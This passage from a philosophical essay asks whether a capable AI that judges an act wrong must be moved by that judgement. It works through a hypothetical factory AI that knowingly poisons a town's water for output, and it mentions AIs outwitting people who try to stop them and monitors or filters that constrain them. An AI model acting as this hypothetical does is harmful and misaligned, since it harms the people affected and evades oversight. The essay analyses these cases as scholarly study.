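The second way is open to a very well-informed AI, because it is doubtful that such reasons exist. In *The Moral Problem*, reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would converge on certain desires. Smith (2024) calls his old argument for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each weigh the other's premises and put their own beliefs in order. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. We could not say which of them reasoned from credible premises without already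 knowing what is desirable, which we were supposed to learn from convergence.

The failure doesn't refute the practicality requirement, which concerns people who *believe* they have moral reasons. Even if they were all mistaken, those who were unmoved by that belief would still be incoherent. But an AI that followed the debate might conclude that there are no such reasons and keep *w* at zero without being incoherent.

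Smith now has a new argument for convergence. He thinks that agents can be better or worse as agents, just as parasites can be better or worse as parasites. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, across as many circumstances as possible. Other agents can interfere with an agent, and so can her own future self. She will be more secure if all agents want everyone to have the capacities for knowledge and for satisfying desires, and don't want to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that these desires are part of being an ideal agent, so anyone who lacks them is open to criticism, whatever else she wants.

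By this standard the factory AI with *w* = 0 is a bad agent, since poisoning people interferes with nearly everything they want to do. But the argument depends on how vulnerable an agent is. Smith grants that an agent could also be secure by dominating everyone else, but objects that this security is fragile, because in slightly different circumstances the agent wouldn't dominate them. This is a good objection for human beings, who are roughly equal in strength, but a weaker one for an AI far more powerful than everyone around it. Smith also postpones arguing that his new account of ideal agents is the best one.

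(He once hoped for something stronger still. *The Moral Problem* contains an argument that moral truths themselves make demands on motivation, which *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements* reconstructs and criticises. Reason requires us to judge what is morally true, and practically rational people are motivated by what they judge, so reason requires us to be motivated by what is morally true. That would cover an AI which had never thought about the town at all. But such an AI has overlooked something, and overlooking a moral fact is a different fault from ignoring one's own judgement.)

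### Sneddon's cases

Andrew Sneddon's objection, as Björklund and colleagues summarise it, concerns people who are motivated to do what they judge right, but only by non-moral considerations. An example would be a landlord who believes he ought to repair a dangerous staircase but repairs it only because he is afraid of being sued. Sneddon argues that such people intuitively make genuine moral judgements and need not be practically irrational. He concludes that both strong internalism and rationality-conditional internalism seem to fail.

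The landlord, however, doesn't violate either thesis as stated. Both require him to be motivated to repair the staircase, and he is. His case is a counterexample only if internalism also requires the motivation to come from the judgement or from what makes the act right. Most internalists probably intend something like that, since otherwise fear of a lawsuit would be enough to satisfy either thesis, but then they have to add the requirement to the thesis.

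A fine would put the factory AI in the landlord's position. Suppose *w* = 0 and poisoning the water now costs the company the equivalent of 15 units.

| | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 100 | 90 | A |
| Fine of 15 | 85 | 90 | B |
| Fine of 15, and the AI is only 1% confident that plan A is wrong | 85 | 90 | B |

With the fine in place, the AI is motivated to choose plan B and also judges that it morally ought to. It even passes Smith's coherence test, because if it believes that its fully rational self would want it to choose plan B, it has a matching desire. But the match is a coincidence, since the last row shows that the AI would make the same choice if it thought there was almost nothing wrong with plan A. On a literal reading of rationality-conditional internalism, the AI counts as practically irrational only once the fine is repealed.

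### What "rational" can mean without moral motivation

The practicality requirement would be empty if "practically rational" just meant being moved by one's moral judgements, as with the condition of normality. Smith's coherence test avoids this because we can apply it to cases about dentists and squash courts without mentioning morality, and the result can surprise us. But the test by itself implies nothing about moral judgements. It applies to them only given the claim that judging an act right includes believing that one has a reason to do it, which the rational amoralist rejects.

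Strandberg describes how many philosophers have come to explain rationality as responding properly to the reasons one is aware of. On that view, being unmoved by a moral reason is irrational by definition. But we must then know that moral considerations are reasons for an agent before we can call it irrational, and the definition would not persuade anyone who doubted this about the factory AI. If "rational" instead means being good at getting what one wants, the AI with *w* = 0 is fully rational. The thesis then implies, as strong internalism does, that the AI isn't making genuine moral judgments.

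Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, presents a similar dilemma, arguing that it is either factually false or conceptually problematic to call people such as psychopaths irrational. Nick Zangwill, as Sharadin reports, argues that people's desires explain why some act on their sincere moral beliefs and others don't better than their rationality does. This is persuasive for Zangwill's example of the mercenary, who plans well, keeps his weapons clean and turns up on time.

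Jamie Dreier raises a more basic challenge in an essay that Sharadin also reviews. His question for realists about reasons is why it should be irrational to be unmoved by one's own judgements about what one has reason to do. According to Sharadin, the question usually gets a blank stare, and Derek Parfit answered that being unmoved isn't irrational. Smith has an explanation, since on his account the judgement is about what the agent would want. Realists who think that reasons have nothing to do with anyone's desires can't use this explanation.

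### What the thesis rules out in the factory

If all these objections fail and Smith's requirement is true, the AI with *w* = 0 that faces no fine must fit one of these descriptions.

| Does it judge that plan A is wrong? | Is it practically rational? | Strong internalism | Rationality-conditional internalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Impossible | Impossible |
| Yes | No | Impossible | Possible |
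| No | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| No | No | Possible | Possible |

Rationality-conditional internalism rules out an AI that judges an act wrong and is unmoved only if the AI is practically rational. Strong internalism rules out such an AI whether or not it is rational. On the rationality-conditional version, then, a practically irrational AI can fully know that it is wrong to poison the town and still poison it without any reluctance.

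So if the thesis is true, this AI is irrational, but it is still possible. Requirements of rationality are standards for judging agents, and agents often fall short of them. A person who hasn't put the two beliefs together may believe for years both that all swans are white and that a particular bird is a black swan. Such a person is necessarily irrational, but it doesn't follow that there are no such people, just as Smith's ranking of parasites doesn't imply that there are no bad parasites.

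The verdict needn't change what the AI does, either. Suppose it reads Smith, agrees with every step and concludes that plan A would be irrational as well as wrong. If the AI deducts *v* points from a plan for being irrational, plan A now scores 100 − *v* against plan B's 90, and the AI switches only if *v* is greater than 10.

Even if a rational agent doesn't need a separate motive to be rational, the AI in question isn't rational, so whatever is supposed to correct it has to work in an agent that lacks the right motives. Smith (2024) imagines one such mechanism, in which someone pinches himself whenever he sees that he doesn't most want to do what he believes he has most reason to do. The pain makes him want to do it. The pinch might be deliberate or a reflex, and Smith says that how self-control works in any particular person is an empirical question.

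An AI could have an equivalent. Its makers might add a monitor that compares the AI's beliefs about its reasons with its choices and raises *w* whenever the two disagree. With this monitor, the AI would spare the town as long as it believed it had most reason to. But its makers would have to build the monitor, or training would have to produce one, and the practicality requirement is equally true of AIs without one.

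## Whether a capable AI is practically rational in the relevant sense

Rationality-conditional internalism is reassuring about advanced AI only if advanced AI will be practically rational in the sense the thesis needs. It's easy to take this for granted, because it sounds odd to call a machine both highly intelligent and irrational. But philosophers use "rational" in at least six senses. For each one we need to ask whether a capable AI would have that kind of rationality, and whether anyone who had it would have to be moved by her moral judgements. (A capable AI, here, is one that is good at achieving goals in a wide range of environments.)

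### Instrumental rationality

In the thinnest sense, being rational is being good at choosing means to one's goals, whatever they are. A capable AI is rational in this sense by definition. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" for roughly the same thing, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". But such skill needn't come with moral motivation. The factory AI with *w* = 0 has output as its only goal, so it is rational in this sense to choose plan A, which makes 100 units and poisons the town's water, over the harmless plan B, which makes 90.

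Instrumental rationality can sometimes lead an agent to acquire moral motivation. Bostrom points out that when others can see an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them. Suppose a supplier can read the AI's formula and sells parts only to AIs whose *w* is at least 20. Without the parts, plan A makes 60 units. With the parts and *w* = 20, the AI will choose plan B and make 90. An AI that cares only about output will therefore set *w* to 20, and from then on a plan's wrongness will count against it. But this depends on what the supplier wants. A supplier that hated the town could get the AI to set *w* to −20 in the same way.

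### Coherent preferences

Decision theorists have a more exact standard, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M if she is indifferent. Write *p*L + (1 − *p*)N for a lottery that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise. There are four axioms:

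1. *Completeness*: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
2. *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. *Continuity*: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some *p* strictly between 0 and 1, *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ~ M.
4. *Independence*: for any N and any *p* above 0 and at most 1, L ≽ M if and only if *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

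The AI with *w* = 0 satisfies all four axioms, provided that it values a lottery at the average number of units it would make. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it ranks lotteries by these averages, and numbers can always be put in order. Continuity can be checked with a third option, closing the plant and making nothing. A 90% chance of plan A and a 10% chance of closure gives an average of 0.9 × 100 = 90 units, so the AI is indifferent between that gamble and plan B. Independence holds because mixing both plans with the same alternative can't reverse their order. If a coin toss decides whether a power cut stops production, plan A is worth 50 units and plan B 45, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 5 but the AI still prefers plan A.

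The same reasoning works for *w* = 20 and for *w* = −20, with the AI's score taking the place of units. The axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, and an AI can satisfy them whether it protects the town, ignores it or wants to harm it. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if designers give an AI its utility function as a separate part, the orthogonality thesis is "trivially true" of it, because they could choose any function.

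We have some reason to expect a capable AI to be coherent. An AI that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay one unit for each swap and end up where it started, three units poorer. This argument doesn't guarantee that an AI will satisfy every axiom in every situation, and we need experiments to find out how coherent existing models' preferences are. But coherence doesn't help the internalist. If "practically rational" means satisfying the axioms, the internalist has to say that the unmoved AI's 99% confidence isn't a moral judgement, and then the condition about rationality makes no difference.

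### The enkratic requirement

John Broome defends a different requirement in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). Roughly, rationality requires you to intend to φ if you believe that you ought to φ and that it is up to you whether you do. Philosophers call this the enkratic requirement, from the Greek for self-control. The "ought" here takes all considerations into account, including moral and prudential ones.

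A version of internalism is almost certainly true of judgements of this kind, because being enkratically rational means intending to do what you believe you ought, overall, to do. But the thesis in question concerns *moral* judgements, which gives the factory AI two ways around the requirement.

The AI can deny that what it morally ought to do is what it ought to do all things considered, like the AI that satisfied Wedgwood's version. Most people think their own pressing needs can sometimes outweigh a trivial promise, or at least understand that view. The AI takes the same attitude to every moral requirement. That may be a terrible mistake about how much morality matters, but the AI's attitudes still fit together, which is what Broome's requirement concerns.

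The AI can also be incoherent on this point alone. Suppose it accepts that it ought, all things considered, to choose plan B, but intends plan A anyway. It is then irrational under Broome's enkratic requirement. A capable AI could still have this fault. Imagine that the AI makes 1,000 decisions a year. In 990 of them, it believes it ought to choose the plan with the most output, and it does. In the other ten, it believes it ought to choose a harmless plan that makes 10 units fewer, but it chooses the plan with the most output instead. This AI satisfies the enkratic requirement in 99% of its decisions, and satisfying it in the rest would reduce output by 100 units a year. Training that rewarded output would not remove the fault and might well make it worse.

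Someone could reasonably object that a weakness limited to moral cases is unrealistic in people. If their beliefs about what they ought to do usually produce intentions, something has to stop this from happening in exactly the moral cases, and self-control seems to be a fairly general ability. But the factory AI never chooses a plan because it believes that it ought to. Its scores determine what it does, and its beliefs happen to agree with the scores in 990 cases out of 1,000.

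The objection has more force against an AI that actually plans by working out what it ought to do. If its conclusions about steel orders and delivery dates guide its actions, we would need some further explanation of why its conclusions about poisoning don't. I think this is the most promising way to link capability to internalism, but the link isn't very secure, because such an AI could still avoid all incoherence by concluding that morality doesn't settle what it ought to do overall.

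### Smith's informed and coherent desires

Smith's standard of full rationality requires information, imagination and unity as well as coherence. A very capable AI should have much of the information. It would know how many people plan A would make ill, for how long and how badly.

The factory AI might also have a perfectly unified set of desires, simply because it has only one. A woman who wants to be a good mother and also wants to work every weekend can learn something about what she really wants by thinking about how these desires conflict. The AI has no such conflict to learn from, so we'd expect it to go on choosing the 100 units even if it gained all the relevant information.

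This is a problem for Smith's derivation, which depends on what an agent believes her fully rational self would want. If full rationality is a matter of information and formal unity, a capable AI that understood its own formula would believe, correctly, that its ideal self would choose plan A, and this belief would not conflict with its desires. Smith could reply that the AI therefore doesn't judge plan A to be wrong, since in his view that judgement includes a belief about having a reason. But then the AI again fails to be a counterexample because it doesn't make the moral judgement, and its rationality is irrelevant. Smith could also make full rationality more demanding by including a desire not to interfere with others, as he does in his recent work. Then we can't infer from an AI's capability that it is fully rational.

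### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Korsgaard's later books, *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), seem to offer something better than either of these results. She argues that certain principles are constitutive of agency, so that nobody can act without being subject to them. She compares actions to houses. A house that lets in the rain is defective as a house, whatever its owner wants from it. In her view, the function of action is to unify the agent, making her effective and the author of her own movements. The principle of taking the means to one's ends makes her effective, and Kant's categorical imperative, the moral law, makes her the author. If this is right, someone who acts immorally is acting badly *as an agent*, and this standard applies to a capable AI because it acts too.

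David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) contains the best-known objection. Even if Korsgaard is right about what agency involves, someone might say that she is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks the aim of constituting herself, and ask why she should care that she isn't an agent. Enoch compares this with chess. To count as playing chess, a person must in some sense be trying to checkmate her opponent, but this gives her a reason to try only if she has a reason to play chess.

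The objection is easier to appreciate with an AI. Korsgaard may deny that what the factory AI does is "action" in the full sense, or call it defective action, but the waste still goes into the river under either description.

Luca Ferrero replies, in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009), that you can't step outside agency to ask whether you have reason to take part in it, as you can with a game of chess. Asking whether you have any reason to be an agent is already deliberating about reasons, which only agents do, so a shmagent who states her challenge gives up her claim to be a shmagent.

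I find this persuasive as a reply to a philosopher who asks for reasons. It's less useful against a machine, which may simply never ask. And the only agency that the reply shows to be inescapable is the minimal sort involved in asking a question and considering the answers. Korsgaard would still have to show that this minimal agency includes a commitment to the moral law, and that is the most disputed part of her view. (Enoch has also answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give you a reason to play it well.)

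A related argument comes from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong says A. Kornai has used as a starting point for thinking about AI morality. Gewirth reasons that any agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue her purposes, so she must claim a right to them. She claims it just because she is an agent, so she has to grant the same right to every other agent. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. The factory AI needs electricity, but it can want it and guard against power cuts without thinking that anybody has a *duty* to supply it. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to the town.

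### Responding to reasons

On the last of the six accounts, to be rational is to respond well to reasons. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit holds roughly that we are rational when we respond well to reasons or apparent reasons. An apparent reason comes from a belief that would give us a reason if it were true. T. M. Scanlon also describes rational creatures as those who can recognise and respond to reasons, but in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he reserves "irrational" for people who fail to have the attitudes they themselves judge they have reason to have.

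Parfit describes a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", in an example that Bostrom quotes. The man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that he will be the one in agony. He could satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at the time of choosing by giving the pains of future Tuesdays a utility of zero. Parfit still thinks the man is irrational, because the fact that something will be agony is a reason to avoid it on any day.

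The factory AI gives zero weight to the town's illness, as the man does to his Tuesdays, and its preferences are just as coherent. If the town's illness is a reason for the AI not to choose plan A, the AI responds badly to reasons and so isn't rational in Parfit's sense. Internalism is very plausible in this sense of "rational". Someone who believes that a plan will poison thousands of people, judges it wrong for that reason, and responds well to apparent reasons will surely be put off the plan to some extent.

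On Bostrom's view, an AI could be capable without responding well to reasons. He says that Parfit's man needn't be unintelligent, but doesn't take a stand on whether he is irrational. He then makes the same point about morality. Even if there were objective moral facts, and anybody who fully comprehended them was motivated to act on them, an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality while lacking "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or the faculty needed to comprehend the moral facts fully. Bostrom concentrates on instrumental rationality because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do, and an AI that falls short of rationality proper may still be able to outwit everybody who tries to stop it.

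### The dilemma

| "Practically rational" means | Would a capable AI be rational? | Is the AI with *w* = 0 rational? | Must a rational judge be moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at choosing means | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having coherent preferences | Largely | Yes | No |
| Intending what one believes one ought to do overall | Perhaps, in most matters | Yes, if it denies that morality settles what it ought to do overall | Only if she thinks that morality does settle it |
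| Having informed and coherent desires | Largely, if unity is only formal | Yes, if it expects its ideal self to want output | Only if she expects her ideal self to want what is right |
| Acting on the principles that constitute agency | In being effective, at least | No, if the moral law is one of them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Responding well to reasons | Not necessarily | No, if the town's illness is a reason for it | Yes, on the same condition |

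The rationality-conditional internalist faces a dilemma. We can expect a capable AI to be practically rational in the thin senses (nearer the top of the table), but this gives us no reason to expect its moral judgements to move it. An AI that was practically rational in the thick senses (nearer the bottom) would be moved by them, but we can't infer that kind of rationality from its capability. Anyone who uses a thin sense to show that advanced AI will be rational, and a thick sense to show that rational agents are moral, is equivocating.

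The dilemma doesn't refute rationality-conditional internalism, which could still be true in one of the thick senses of "rational". An internalist who holds it in that sense can say that the unmoved AI is irrational and that this is a serious criticism. But she can't use the thesis to predict that such AIs won't exist without a further argument that an agent rational in the thin senses will eventually be rational in a thick one too.

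### What the orthogonality thesis covers

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that no such argument will succeed in general, though he allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to represent very complex goals, and an intelligent system with a strong goal of becoming unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gets some support from the Humean theory of motivation, but Bostrom gives three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its makers might build it so differently from us that it had nothing we could clearly call beliefs or desires, yet still steered the world towards some outcome.

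The first is compatible with strong internalism. An AI with *w* = 0.01 is moved by its judgement that plan A is wrong, but still chooses it. The second fits the view of internalists who say that the unmoved AI doesn't really make a moral judgement.

Armstrong defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't absurdly complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues mainly by listing what anyone who denies this has to believe. If the goal is to maximise output whatever happens to the town, a denier has to say that no efficient algorithm with this goal could exist, and so that no pattern of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. A human society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to design one would have to fail, and a rich society that adopted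 the goal itself would be unable to achieve it. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to reconcile with what we know of human nature, and the history of industrial pollution seems to support him.

I think Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis succeeds, but it establishes only part of what the unmoved AI requires. The thesis relates intelligence to goals, so the argument shows that an AI could be capable and pursue an immoral goal. The unmoved AI must also know that its goal is immoral. An AI that is capable in ethics will be able to answer moral questions correctly, but internalists and externalists disagree about whether its answers express moral judgements. Armstrong leaves the literature on moral realism aside because he thinks its disputes can't currently be resolved empirically.

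Neither Bostrom's thesis nor Armstrong's establishes how likely an immoral superintelligence is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts that Bostrom's arguments should stop us from assuming that AI will automatically behave morally, but argues that people move from the theoretical possibility of immoral AI to an exaggerated estimate of the chance of hostile AI. Someone could accept orthogonality and still think that the kinds of AI we are likely to build will come to care about morality as they become more capable. There are two main suggestions about how that might happen.

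### Does general intelligence include reflection on goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who worry about superintelligence rely on two different notions of intelligence. Explaining how an AI could escape human control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Explaining how it could have any goal at all requires instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal without questioning it. But a generally intelligent agent can reflect on its goals, and humans sometimes change theirs as a result.

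Müller and Cannon use the example of "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and vastly improved version of the program that plays Go. According to people who worry about such a system, it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and it would realise that it can't win if someone switches it off. Yet it apparently never thinks that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. To think of robbing a bank, it has to consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there and not go on to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing, since the line "seems to be arbitrary".

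Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could have such thoughts, and the worriers can accept this. Häggström replies by distinguishing being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence should make an agent *less* able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He suggests that for an AI whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" just means "leading to more wins", so it will consider the claim that keeping promises is better and reject it. But he doesn't need this odd reading of "better", and he himself raises the worry that it assumes a kind of subjectivism. The AI could use "better" in Müller and Cannon's sense, agree that keeping promises is better, and carry on playing to win. It would then have all the thoughts on their list, but some would not affect what it did.

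"Reflecting on goals" can also mean two things. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide which goals matter as the battle changes. In their example, the general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, so she gives up a means for the sake of an end she hasn't questioned. The factory AI can do that too. It might drop this month's production target to keep the machines in good repair. To question output as a goal, it would have to judge output by some other standard and care about the result.

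The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer is partly a matter of definition, and it leaves open which of the two goals a capable AI would have. An AI with the second goal would be much safer.

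Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that human beings revise their goals. Dung offers two replies. The first is that our truly final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are an awkward case for this reply, although they may still have the drive and act against it. The second reply, which seems better to me, is that even if reasoning can change people's final goals, training may fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, so we can't assume that it resembles us in this respect.

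Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. They object that anyone who relies on this possibility would have to defend it, and that an AI without motivation might not be dangerous. The second objection confuses an AI with no motivation at all, which would do nothing, with the unmoved AI, which lacks only moral motivation and pursues output very effectively. As for the first, the burden seems to me to fall on those who think an AI like the factory AI must start to care once it is clever enough. We can describe how the factory AI works in one line of arithmetic, and they should tell us what would change the value of *w*.

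### Does learning about the world teach an AI to care?

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, draws on child development to argue for a "root connection" between moral and general learning. An infant depends on the people around her for everything, so she has to predict what they will do. To do this well, she has to represent what they want and believe, even where it differs from what she wants and believes. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it unfair or harmful.

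Railton doesn't think this requires feelings. He thinks an AI could model other people's states from their behaviour and "accord intrinsic weight to others' imputed goals" when it compares possible actions. But an AI could model people without giving their goals any weight. Any capable AI that deals with people will have to model them, just as a confidence trickster needs an excellent model of his victim. The factory AI might predict the town's illnesses, protests and lawsuits in great detail and still give the townspeople's goals no weight.

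Railton's argument for the second achievement is social. People with "Machiavellian" personalities can do well by exploiting a community that others have built, but building and sustaining one that is good at gaining knowledge is a different task. In experiments on trust, such people are more likely to play in the way economists call rational, and no known human community mostly plays that way. Railton compares imaginary self-driving cars that pool what they learn about the roads with cars that each keep their data for competitive advantage. The cars that share will learn to drive safely much sooner.

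This is a good argument about agents that have different goals and need one another. But a fleet of cars can also pool its data because one company owns them all. A thousand copies of the AI with *w* = 0 would all want the same output, so they could share everything they learned without caring about anyone outside the factory. They could also learn a great deal from the human community by reading what we have written. Railton may be right that intelligence as we know it could only have developed among creatures who were responsive to each other's interests, but it doesn't follow that an AI has to develop in the same way.

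Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that certain final goals are a *precondition* for having or learning certain abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning lets goals and abilities vary independently, since it can make a system skilled at earning almost any reward. He admits that this argument has limits. Rewards mustn't be too rare, or the system has too little to learn from. The argument also doesn't fit inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system tries to infer a goal from people's behaviour instead of receiving a fixed reward. And it is less clear what final goals, if any, a system trained in other ways would have.

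Language models are a more complicated case than Dung's short treatment suggests. He counts them on his side because developers apply reinforcement learning after the initial training. But most of a model's general ability comes from that initial training, in which it learns to predict human text. So we haven't really seen a wide variety of rewards each produce a generally capable system from scratch. Still, the single objective of prediction has produced systems that can discuss promises, fairness and harm with some skill. Prediction isn't a moral goal, so this is some evidence against the idea that a system must care about ethics to become good at reasoning about it. But in learning to predict people who care, a model may also pick up some of their concern, and Railton could reasonably cite that possibility in his favour.

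(A reward is not the same thing as a goal, either. A system that earns rewards for output might come to want something that merely went along with output during training. This makes it harder for designers to choose an AI's goals, but it doesn't make those goals more likely to be moral.)

### AI as a norm-committed agent

Recent philosophical work on AI agency tends to keep moral commitment separate from capability. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask whether an AI without feelings could be a person in the sense John Rawls used in his political philosophy. Such a person can form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good for her, and also has the capacity for a sense of justice. Rawls thought that an agent could have the first power without the second, since "merely rational agents lack a sense of justice". That is a fair description of the factory AI, except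 that it has never revised its conception of the good.

They argue that an AI could have a sense of justice without being conscious. Having one involves acting *from* principles of justice, not just in accordance with them, and they think what matters here is how robust the disposition is. Someone who acts from a principle will follow it even when breaking it would benefit her, unlike someone who complies strategically and will stop as soon as circumstances change.

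We can apply this test to the factory. The AI with *w* = 0 complies only strategically, since a fine of 15 units makes it choose plan B only until the government repeals the fine. The AI with *w* = 20 needs no fine, but it will still accept an equally wicked plan that makes more than 109.8 units. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require a disposition that holds across the full range of political circumstances, and it isn't clear that any finite *w* would satisfy them.

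They don't believe current AI systems have the two powers, and don't expect future models to develop them spontaneously. If an AI ever has them, they think it will most likely be because its makers chose an architecture and training method for that purpose. They mention several mechanisms that might work, including documents that set out an AI's principles and software that intercepts forbidden actions. I would hesitate to count the software, because an AI that keeps trying to poison the town and is stopped each time by a filter doesn't seem to be acting from a principle.

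Fleig-Goldstein's *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026) also distinguishes being committed to a norm from merely conforming to it. A person can be committed to fighting climate change while admitting that she does too little about it, and a system can conform perfectly without any commitment. Fleig-Goldstein cites Raphaël Millière's (2025) criticism that the usual training methods produce only "shallow alignment", in which a model learns to refuse some requests without learning to reason about conflicts between its norms.

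Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for commitment to a norm, based on a capacity he calls meta-reflection. An agent with this capacity keeps performing as well as its resources allow by changing how it thinks when those resources change. Suppose engineers halve the time the factory AI has for examining its plans. If it is committed to keeping the water clean, it might switch to a cruder rule and refuse to discharge anything it hasn't tested, whereas if it has merely learned to run a certain safety check, it might run half the check and carry on. Fleig-Goldstein thinks meta-reflection is necessary and sufficient for being committed to a norm.

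An advantage of the test is that we can apply it without first deciding whether an AI has beliefs and desires. But Fleig-Goldstein defines rationality as a relation between a way of thinking, a goal and an environment, so the test always measures commitment to some *particular* aim. The AI with *w* = 0 would easily pass the test for commitment to output, because if it had half the time, it would look for quicker ways to find the most productive plan. With the fine in force, it might also pass the test for commitment to clean water, because it would keep finding new ways to avoid discharges as its resources shrank. We would have to remove the fine to find out that it had no commitment to clean water.

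## Surveys of philosophers and the public

Arguments over internalism depend heavily on which characters people find possible, and philosophers disagree about that. Lenman thinks a planet of unmoved moral scientists is preposterous, while Svavarsdóttir sees nothing impossible in Patrick. Researchers have therefore asked larger groups, including people with no theory to defend.

### The PhilPapers surveys

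In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers, "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?" Among metaethicists, according to Dung, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80% accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 16.74% gave some other answer. (The total is above 100% because people could choose more than one answer.) These percentages fit a group of 221 people, with 91 for internalism and 99 for externalism, which would give externalism a lead of eight people. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered, internalism led by 41.01% to 39.33%, according to the survey's results page.

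Opinion seems to have moved a little towards externalism. *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2015) reports that 45 of 102 metaethicists in an earlier PhilPapers survey favoured internalism and 37 favoured externalism. The results page also shows that, among philosophers in general, support for internalism fell from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%. This time the percentages include those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

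The question didn't separate the versions of internalism, and about 6% of respondents called it too unclear to answer. Someone who thinks nobody could make a moral judgement without being moved would choose "internalism", and so would someone who thinks only that a whole community of amoralists is impossible. Many of the philosophers who chose internalism could allow that the AI that runs the factories knows right from wrong but gives its moral verdicts no weight, on the grounds that it is abnormal, irrational or part of a community that cares. Strong internalism rules this out, but the survey doesn't show how many of them hold it.

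It is also hard to tell from the figures how many philosophers accept the premises of Häggström's argument that a superintelligence would be moral. That argument needs moral realism as well as internalism, and Dung notes that 65.35% of metaethicists accept or lean towards realism. Both premises are fairly popular, but the percentages are compatible with anything from about 7% to about 41% of metaethicists holding both. Dung suspects that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the true figure towards the lower end.

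### Nichols's psychopath

Björnsson and colleagues argue for asking people outside philosophy whether amoralists are possible, because the public is less likely to have a stake in the answer. Non-cognitivists have a motive to find amoralists impossible, since they build their theories around the link between judgement and motivation. Realists have the opposite motive because their theories centre on facts that don't depend on anyone's concerns.

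There is another reason if internalism is a claim about ordinary concepts. Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, treat it as a thesis that is true because of what moral words conventionally mean. If so, how ordinary speakers use those words is evidence for or against it. (Surveys bear much less on Bedke's version, which depends on the history of moral judgement. People could be wrong about that history, just as they could be wrong about what the spleen does.)

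Shaun Nichols published an early experiment of this kind in 2002. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people for their money. John has no emotional reaction to hurting others, and says he knows it is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John *really understands* that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85% said yes. Nichols took this to count against Smith's rationality-conditional internalism, since John appears to be rational, to understand morality and to be unmoved by it.

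The result doesn't clearly bear on Smith's version. As Richard Joyce pointed out, the story never says that John is practically rational in Smith's sense. A student who thought John deeply irrational could answer yes and still agree with Smith. The result would count more heavily against strong internalism, which makes no exception for irrational people. But Björnsson and colleagues observe that John might still have a faint reluctance to hurt people, which his desire for money outweighs. In that case, he isn't a counterexample to strong internalism either.

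They also repeated the experiment word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said that John really understands. Among 40 American college students, the figure was 50%. The drop from 85% to 48% is unlikely to be due to chance, even though Nichols's sample was small. His students were taking an introductory philosophy class, which may have influenced their answers.

### Strandberg and Björklund's six scenarios

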